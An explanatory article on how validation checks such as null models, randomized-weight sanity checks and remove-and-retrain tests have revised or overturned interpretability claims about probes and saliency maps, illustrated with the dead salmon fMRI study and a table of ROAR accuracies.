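# Interpretability claims revised or overturned by validation checks

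## What is a validation check, and what can it do to a claim?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Neural networks are the programs behind current AI systems, and they learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most interpretability findings are claims about things nobody can see directly, such as that a certain word swayed a decision or that one component of a network retrieves a fact. A validation check, or control, is an extra experiment whose result would differ if the claim were false. Researchers have often skipped this step. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. When researchers did run such checks, a fair number of well-known claims had to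 be changed.

### The dead salmon

The standard illustration comes from neuroscience. Functional MRI (fMRI) maps brain activity by detecting the changes in blood flow that go with it. A scan divides the head into small blocks, or voxels, about 130,000 of them in a typical volume, and the analyst tests each voxel to see whether its signal changed while the subject did a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead fish through this procedure. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it which emotion each person must have been feeling, and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. (Their 2009 poster gives 15 photographs, the later journal version 48.)

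They then applied a threshold like those used in many fMRI studies. A voxel counted as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests, and if it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

Even at a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight of 8,064 voxels would pass by chance alone. These false positives also tend to cluster, because neighbouring voxels carry similar signals and the usual preprocessing blurs the image further, so requiring a minimum cluster size removes fewer of them than one might expect. One standard correction limits the probability of even a single false positive across all the tests (the family-wise error rate), and another limits the expected share of false positives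 among the voxels reported (the false discovery rate). With either limit set at 5% or 25%, no active voxels remained in the salmon.

In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues point out that every major fMRI software package already included these corrections, yet only 193 of 260 relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had.

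### What a network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training and then stay fixed. Suppose a toy network scores film reviews, and one of its units multiplies the number of times "superb" occurs by 2 and the number of times "dull" occurs by −1, then adds the results. The 2 and the −1 are weights. For a review with two "superb"s and one "dull", the unit outputs 3. This output is an activation, an intermediate value that depends on the input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before, so a second layer could combine this unit's activation with that of a unit that responds to "not". Real networks have millions or billions of weights that nobody chose by hand, which is why they need interpreting.

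Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as whole words or smaller word pieces, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of blocks then updates the vectors. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes each block as having an attention sublayer, which mixes information across tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel. In "I left the film because it dragged", one head might carry information from "film" to the position of "it". At the token "Paris", an MLP might add numbers that later layers can use to produce "France".

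### Four kinds of claim

The simplest interpretability claim is that a particular part of the input mattered. A saliency map, or attribution, gives each pixel or word a score for its influence on the output. For a hostile film review, it might give "dull" a high score and "the" a score near zero.

To test a claim that a layer encodes some property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only the vectors at layer 6, then layer 6 holds that information in a form that a simple classifier can use. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) interprets high accuracy from a linear probe this way. High accuracy doesn't establish whether the network uses the information, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still urges researchers to consider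 carefully what they can conclude from its presence alone.

To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher stores one component's activation from the Italian prompt, inserts it while the model processes the French one, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The experiment can't show whether the component also carries information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

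The remaining claim is that a direction is a feature. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for weighted combinations of units instead. A layer's activation is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, and a weighted combination of units is a direction in that space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a set of these directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A researcher then reads the texts on which one direction is strongly active and labels it by what they share. If they all mention bridges, for example, it becomes the bridge feature.

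### A random network that seems to recognise praise

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran an interpretability equivalent of the salmon experiment. They gave random weights to the architecture of BERT, a transformer from Google, so the model had learned nothing from text. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the token vectors of each sentence, and analyzed the averages in two ordinary ways. Several principal components (the main axes along which the vectors vary) correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the label better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

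A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, because random layers scramble text in the same way every time. Sentences containing "superb" therefore produce similar activations, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn to associate those activations with praise. Its accuracy comes from the words in the input and its own training.

The probe result therefore needs a different remedy from the salmon result. The salmon's active voxels were noise, and better statistics removed them. The probe detects something real, so more data would, if anything, improve its score. The error is in the step from "a probe can read sentiment here" to "the network has learned to represent sentiment". Méloux and colleagues themselves say that the difficulties of AI interpretability go deeper than the oversight in the salmon study, which a correction for multiple tests could fix.

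### Null models, baselines and positive controls

Both demonstrations use a null model, a system that certainly lacks the claimed structure, so the method should find nothing there. Baseline is a broader term for any reference score that a result has to beat. For a probe with two equally common labels, the obvious baseline is 50%, the score from guessing, but a probe on the random BERT beats it. The probe's score on a trained BERT should therefore be compared with the higher score it gets on the same architecture with random weights.

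Méloux and colleagues turn that comparison into a test. Train a probe on the real network and record its score. Then randomize the network *B* times, train a fresh probe each time, and count the number *k* of random networks whose probe does at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches (1/21 is about 0.048). Researchers have also randomized models to test saliency maps, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs in the same way, finding similar scores for trained and random models in many settings.

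Null models guard against only one kind of error, since a method that never reported anything would pass all of them. A method also needs a positive control, a case where the claimed structure is known to be present and the method should find it. Such cases are unusually easy to make in neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe toy networks with handcrafted weights, and programs that researchers compile directly into a model's weights, so that the right explanation is known in advance. They cite one tool for tracing behaviour to components, which its developers tested on a simple model with a known algorithm. But handmade networks are small and tidy, so success on them is only modest evidence that a method will work on a large trained model.

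### What a check can do to a claim

A check can leave a claim overturned, narrowed, reinterpreted or upheld. The claim that the salmon's brain responded to the photographs was overturned as false. Méloux and colleagues also ran their test on three probing tasks, and the results illustrate the other outcomes.

For sentiment they used 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, and no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random models. This is a claim reinterpreted. The probe's accuracy was a sound measurement, but it answered the question whether a classifier can recover sentiment from text that has passed through such a network, and not whether training had taught the network anything about sentiment. (The gap over the random models did widen in later layers, so the test does not prove that training added nothing.)

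The second task was part-of-speech tagging (telling nouns from verbs and so on), with 500 sentences. Here only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random models, and by a much smaller margin than over a naive baseline. This result would narrow a claim that BERT's layers in general build up grammatical information to a claim about the middle layers.

The third task revisits Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that language models represent geography. A probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from a small Pythia model's activations on the place's name. Its score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the prediction accounts for. The null model here kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the blocks after them. R² was already about 0.45 before the first block, and the random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final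 layers scored significantly higher, so the claim is upheld, although a good part of the information the probe uses was present before the first block.

The outcome of a check depends a good deal on the claim's wording. The claim that sentiment is recoverable from BERT's activations passes the test above, but the claim that BERT's training put it there does not, and papers have not always made clear which they meant.

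### Checks on methods and checks on findings

The salmon study showed that a certain procedure can indicate activity where there is none, so results from that procedure are weak evidence until somebody corrects the statistics. It did not refute any particular study of human brains. Bennett and colleagues say that an unknown number of the uncorrected results may be false positives, and presumably many are not. In general, a check on a method lowers or raises the credibility of everything the method has produced, but it doesn't settle whether any particular result is correct.

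A check on a single finding tests a prediction the finding makes. For example, if an attention head supplies the name of a capital city, removing the head's contribution should damage the model's answer. If it doesn't, that is evidence against the claim about this head in this model, but only weak evidence against the method that produced the claim. It is also risky to trust a finding because its method has been validated, since a method that passed its controls on a toy network can still give a wrong answer about a large one.

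### When the check is wrong

A control is an experiment too, and it can mislead, for example by being too strict. The Bonferroni correction, the best-known correction for multiple tests, sets its threshold needlessly high when neighbouring voxels are correlated. Bennett and colleagues warn that it then throws out real activity along with the noise.

Comparison with a null model may also test something different from what the reader has in mind. Méloux and colleagues caution that their grammar result does not mean BERT's outer layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already available from the tokens and survives random layers, so a trained layer can contain plenty of it and still do no better than the null model.

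Interventions can also mislead. Altering an input or an activation can push a model into states that never arose in training, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the claim. Redundancy can hide a component's role, as in a small example from Méloux and colleagues. A system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating A, which here means setting it to 0, leaves the output correct because B still holds the value of X. Ablating B alone changes nothing either. A researcher who relied on these two checks would conclude that neither component matters, though the output depends entirely on the pair. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 shows that this conclusion is wrong, because the output changes to 1.

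For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues seem too quick to call a hypothesis invalid when a second method of description disagrees with the first. The disagreement means that at least one of the two is wrong, and finding out which requires a further experiment, preferably on a system whose workings are already known.

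## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Seven years before the random-BERT experiment, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of comparison on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They applied popular methods for drawing saliency maps to a trained network and to a copy with random weights. A map that explains why the trained network labelled a photograph "bird" should look different for the copy, which has learned nothing about birds. Two of the methods produced nearly the same map for both networks. Later researchers found faults in the test, and some of its conclusions now hold only in a weaker form.

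### How a gradient map comes about

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score, or logit, for each class. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel value is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. If raising a value by 0.01 raises the "bird" score by 0.03, its gradient is 3. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all pixel values in a single pass, working back layer by layer from the class score to the image. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original saliency method as displaying the largest absolute gradient of the three.

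On its way back, the signal has to cross the network's rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. In the true gradient, the signal gets through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass, since a unit that is switched off doesn't respond to small changes. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal to be positive. An older method, DeconvNet, requires only that the returning signal be positive.

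Suppose four units have forward inputs 3, −1, 2 and 5, and returning signals 0.5, 2, −1 and 0.8. The true gradient sends back 0.5, 0, −1 and 0.8. Guided backpropagation sends back 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.8, and DeconvNet sends back 0.5, 2, 0 and 0.8. The −1 that guided backpropagation drops meant that more activity in the third unit would lower the class score. Wang and colleagues count this as a clear drawback, because the method can't identify evidence against a class. But true gradient maps are very noisy, while guided backpropagation produces something close to a line drawing of the object.

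The 2018 study also covered several related methods. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. GradCAM follows the gradient only as far back as the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image.

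### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues explain their test with a function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If training produced the weights 3 and −1, and random values of 0.2 and 0.7 then replace them, the map changes from (3, −1) to (0.2, 0.7). The gradient is therefore sensitive to the weights, as it should be.

Gradient × input reflects the weights of this function less clearly. For the input (10, 0), it gives (30, 0) with the trained weights and (2, 0) with the random ones. Display programs usually rescale maps to a common range, which turns both into (1, 0). The second input scores zero whatever its weight, because its value is zero. In the extreme case, an edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model, so changing the weights would not affect its output.

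The researchers tested an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). In the cascading version, they randomized the weights one block after another, from the output layer downwards, until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for Inception. In the other version, they randomized a single layer at a time and left the rest as trained. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

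They measured the similarity between the original map and the new one in four ways. Spearman rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The other two measures were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and the correlation between the directions of local edges in the two maps. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

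"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" found that the gradient map changed as the network's weights were randomized, and judged GradCAM sensitive too. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. An extra demonstration used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's bone age from skeletal X-rays. Guided backpropagation drew virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights.

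With integrated gradients and gradient × input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks of Inception had been randomized, and measures based on absolute values and visual structure also indicated that the map resembled the original. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same pixels still stood out, but their signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, no longer matched those in the original map.

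GradCAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed, so the judgement that GradCAM is sensitive to the model's learned weights must rest on other evidence. Its maps are smooth and coarse, and two smooth maps of the same image can easily look alike.

### Randomizing the labels

A network can also lack knowledge because its training labels were random. In the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2, and trained the same architecture until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network could do this only by memorizing, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using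 the same test images.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives the example of a model that diagnoses patients from CT scans. If the explanation of a diagnosis stays the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

| Method | Weights randomized | Labels randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
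| GradCAM | Map changes, though SSIM stays high | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but positive scores still cover most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation responded slightly to the labels. But Adebayo and colleagues stress that an analyst who saw only the maps from the network trained on shuffled labels would find them plausible, whether they came from guided backpropagation, integrated gradients or gradient × input.

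For the last two methods, the cause is multiplication by the image. When the researchers multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of a gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the product, especially for images like MNIST digits that are mostly black. Convolution adds to the effect. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern differs between edges and uniform areas, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

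### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what backpropagation-based saliency maps compute. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. Each filter w is applied to a small patch y of the image and is on if the product w·y is positive. The saliency map at that patch is the sum of the filters that are on, each weighted by the output weight V that connects it to the chosen class.

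Random filters point in all directions, but those that are on for a given patch lean towards it, because that is what a positive product means. If the filter weights have standard deviation c, the average contribution is

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖,

where 1(·) equals one for filters that are on and zero for the others. This is a vector in the direction of the patch itself. In the true gradient, the output weights V are positive as often as negative, so these leanings cancel and noise is left over. Guided backpropagation discards the negative V, and with only positive multipliers the leanings add up. Each patch gets back a scaled copy of itself, and the copies together form the input image. Nothing in the sum depends on which class the researcher chose.

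The accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In practice, a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognizable tabby cat. A fully connected network, where every unit sees the whole image, produced only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, it couldn't match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

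Trained networks recover only part of the image because their filters respond to edges and textures but not to flat areas, which drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, a standard 16-layer classifier. With random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, but with trained weights it lost much of the background. The map therefore depends on the convolutional filters, which contradicts the strongest reading of the 2018 conclusion, that the map is independent of the model.

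A guided backpropagation map depends very little on the network's upper layers. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and left the rest random, the guided map was nearly the same as for the fully trained network. They also drew maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the two gradient maps differed much more on average than the two guided maps. Finally, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed a good deal, but the guided map barely changed.

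Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, treat guided backpropagation as one of a family of methods that replace the true gradient with a modified backward rule. In these methods, signals that start out different for different classes can converge as they pass back through the layers. For example, suppose a rule adds only positive amounts, and each backward step replaces two scores (a, b) with ((2a + b)/3, (a + 2b)/3). If one class starts at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), they are at (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67) after one step, and at (0.506, 0.494) and (0.494, 0.506) after four. By the time the signal reaches the image, the difference between the classes has nearly vanished.

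Guided backpropagation doesn't fit this toy rule exactly, because its weights keep their signs, but it also discards negative signals at every ReLU. Sixt and colleagues find that convergence can occur only with a modified backward rule. Methods that use the true gradient or treat the model as a black box don't have this problem, although they may have other weaknesses.

### Does integrated gradients fail?

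The mixed result for integrated gradients led to a dispute about which comparison matters. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied that it passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores instead of absolute values. The figures from Adebayo and colleagues show both comparisons and support this claim. But a person looking at a heat map that shows only intensity sees absolute values, and the map of a random network looks convincing to them.

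In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between image and baseline, a factor that contains no information about the model. On an Inception network under cascading randomization, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the full method. The rank correlation was near zero for both versions after the first step. Whether integrated gradients passes the check therefore depends on the similarity measure and on whether the multiplier is included.

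The problem largely disappeared on text. When integrated gradients scored the tokens for a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative, the typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero once the weights were random, with or without the multiplier. A token's score is a sum over the many numbers in its vector, in which positive and negative contributions cancel, and a token vector has no visible outline that could survive. The failure of integrated gradients in 2018 is therefore narrower than it looked, since it concerns images shown in a way that hides the sign.

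Kokhlikyan and colleagues drew the new weights with Xavier initialization, unlike Adebayo, and warn that some effects depend on that choice. A partly randomized network can also behave strangely. Infidelity measures how badly a map accounts for changes in the output when the input changes. For the full method on Inception, it rose from about 2.8 to about 12.7 million once randomization reached the middle of the network. For BERT, it stayed negligible throughout.

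### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the sanity checks. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. Random convolutional networks also respond to the digit, since the image contains nothing else. The maps for the trained and random networks can therefore agree even when the method is sound. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since most show one centred object.

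In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the researcher tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld propose to average over tasks. If S(x; M) is the map for image x and model M, the effect of training on the map is

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x),

where Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability of task t given the image. The 2018 test is the special case that includes only natural tasks.

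They then built tasks with a known right answer. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group that determined the label (such as an espresso) and one from a group that didn't affect it (such as a baboon). They fine-tuned ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

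Guided backpropagation passed both tests. For the pair of photographs, its map for the fine-tuned network covered only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one without the fine-tuning covered both pictures. In the test with added shapes, it highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. The plain gradient did equally well, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the sanity check to prefer either method.

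Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, which requires the kind of visual judgement that Adebayo and colleagues distrusted. It is still good evidence that the maps depend on the model, since they picked out a region known in advance to be the right one. It is weaker as a defence of guided backpropagation. Both methods faced the same task on the original MNIST and ImageNet images and only one of them failed, so the choice of task can't be the whole explanation. The experiments also did not include maps of two different classes from a single network, where Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation hardly distinguished the classes. A network trained to ignore baboons may well have filters that no longer pass on baboon texture. Guided backpropagation would reveal that but could still be unable to separate the evidence for "espresso" from the evidence for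 "banana".

### Noise gets the best score

A more general criticism concerns the gradient's good result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise does very well on the test. For two maps A and B, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 1, a covariance of 0.5 and C = 0.01, the factor is about 0.5. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor falls to about 0.005. Since low similarity after randomization counts as success, a method that returned fresh noise every time would be hard to beat. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics much like noise. The gradient's low similarity is thus partly a reward for being noisy, and the test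 can't separate this from real sensitivity to the weights.

Binder and colleagues took up the problem because two kinds of evaluation gave conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they measured how fast the class score fell as they blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest, one by one. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network by redistribution rules, clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The same methods did badly in the randomization test. Several of the researchers had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise can be checked on paper.

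The occlusion result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Blurring the object in a photograph usually lowers the score for the right class, so a method that outlines objects will do well even if it can't tell classes apart. Binder and colleagues themselves say that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, because the altered images are partly implausible and the result varies with the kind of alteration.

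### What randomization leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that parts of a faithful map should stay the same in the early stages of the cascading test, which begins at the output and leaves the lower layers with their trained weights. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake surface, randomizing the layers above can't make the network respond to it, so the map has to leave the lake blank before and after randomization. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, faces, fish outlines and a flagstick stayed prominent, while grass and water stayed blank.

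Strong activations also tend to remain important after the weights are randomized. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit above through random weights with mean zero, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times every activation in the weak group. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong group raises the unit's input, the weak group raises it more in at most about 3% of random draws. The same regions of the image therefore still dominate the network's function, even though randomization has completely changed that function.

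Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, a classifier built around them, Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. Since the model had barely changed, a good explanation of it should also stay nearly the same.

They accept the 2018 study's premise that disturbing a model's weights should disturb the explanation, but they reject the use of similarity scores to rank methods. In their view, the score can only show whether randomization had an effect. They suggest comparing only the pixels to which the unrandomized layers respond, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They concede that both changes are difficult to define in general and would have to fit each architecture, so the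 test would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. They think randomizing from the bottom up might be more informative because it destroys the strong activations first.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image, so there are more decisions to explain. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0), using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They scored the maps of 15 images on six visual criteria, with higher scores meaning more sensitivity to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, the integrated gradients methods scored 5 and the guided backpropagation methods scored 1.

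Guided backpropagation differs from the true gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on this detector guided backpropagation is the ordinary gradient, which is why it passes the test. This fits the theory of Nie and colleagues well, and it means that any verdict on guided backpropagation applies to the method with a particular architecture. Faster R-CNN shows another weakness of SSIM. Its maps contain a checkerboard pattern that remains when the weights are random, and SSIM counts this pattern as similarity.

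The overall conclusion is shaky. Padmanabhan and colleagues report in their results that all the methods pass the weight test, but they conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The label test they describe used only an SSD detector, and no method failed it. With 15 images and criteria that depend on the researchers' visual judgment, the differences between detectors are suggestive at best.

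### The verdict since 2018

Recent papers mostly treat the failure of modified backpropagation as settled and debate what the maps mean. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that these methods often give nearly identical pictures even after randomization has drastically altered the model's decisions. It proposes that the maps show the input information used in the decision, rather than scoring how much each input mattered. This would explain why the methods can expose spurious correlations, where a classifier relies on something irrelevant in the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, lists sanity-check failures among the common failure modes of attribution methods and traces such failures to modelling choices that users rarely see.

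The claim against guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM holds up best of the original claims, in a narrower form. In ReLU networks, the guided map reflects mostly the image and the convolutional filters, and very little of the layers that turn features into a class. The theory, the class comparisons and the panda experiment all show that it does not explain why a network chose one class over another. The broader claim that such maps are independent of the model is false, as the missing backgrounds in VGG-16 and the espresso pictures show. Integrated gradients did not deserve the same reputation, because its signed scores do respond to the weights.

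Failing a randomization test is more informative about a saliency method than passing one. A method that ignores the upper layers can't explain what they do, however the similarity between maps is measured. But a gradient map that changes under randomization has only passed a test that noise would also pass. Trusting the map requires separate evidence that the pixels it marks influenced the output.

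## Does removing the pixels marked as important show that they mattered?

The direct way to test whether the pixels marked by a saliency map influenced the prediction is to remove them and run the network again, and researchers usually compare attribution methods this way. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the prediction may collapse no matter which pixels are removed.

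### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

The images in MNIST are almost black and white, so early experimenters could remove a pixel by inverting it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the name "pixel flipping" to this practice, which others extended to colour photographs. A colour pixel has no obvious opposite, so the experimenter must choose a substitute, such as grey, black or a random colour. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed replacing regions of the image, starting with those the saliency map ranked highest, and treated a large average fall in the class score as a sign of a good map.

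Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write this average, the area over the perturbation curve, as

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₁ᴸ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩,

where f is the probability of the class the network originally favoured, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, L is the number of removals and the angle brackets average over images. Suppose the probability of "goldfish" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three steps. The losses are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the AOPC is 1.9/4, or 0.475. With a poorer map the probability might go from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, for an AOPC of 0.3. An experimenter can also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case a slow fall is the good result.

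*RISE* (2018) introduced an attribution method of the same name and uses two metrics to evaluate it. The deletion metric is the area under the probability curve as pixels are removed, so a smaller area is better. With the numbers above, the better map scores 0.40 and the poorer one 0.63. The insertion metric starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better. Neither metric relies on human judgment of what a good explanation looks like.

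### The damage itself lowers the score

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the damage alone. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with a constant colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, dropped from 76.68% to 0.5% on the test images. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

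So the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it because the images were too different from its training data. Accuracy without retraining also fell steeply when the three basic saliency methods in the study chose the pixels instead. A reader shown only those curves would have concluded that the maps were good, even though a random ranking also produced a steep curve.

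Comparing several methods without a random ranking doesn't solve this, because some patterns of removed pixels damage an image more than others. One map may get a better deletion score because its pattern disrupts the network more.

### Remove and retrain

ROAR, short for remove and retrain, takes the damage out of the comparison by letting the network get used to it:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
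2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the modified training images, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
4. Repeat the training until there are five networks, and average their accuracies.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

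Hooker and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They used 18 ways of ranking pixels and added a companion test in which they kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. In all, they made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs.

The basic methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The ensemble methods combined the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. An edge filter, which doesn't use the network, was a second control alongside the random ranking. Lower accuracy after removing the pixels a map marks as important is a better result for that map.

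| Ranking (ImageNet) | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 72.89 | 71.94 | 71.61 | 70.56 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.72 | 72.03 | 71.68 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.91 | 71.18 | 71.48 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 69.35 | 60.28 | 41.55 | 29.45 | 11.09 |
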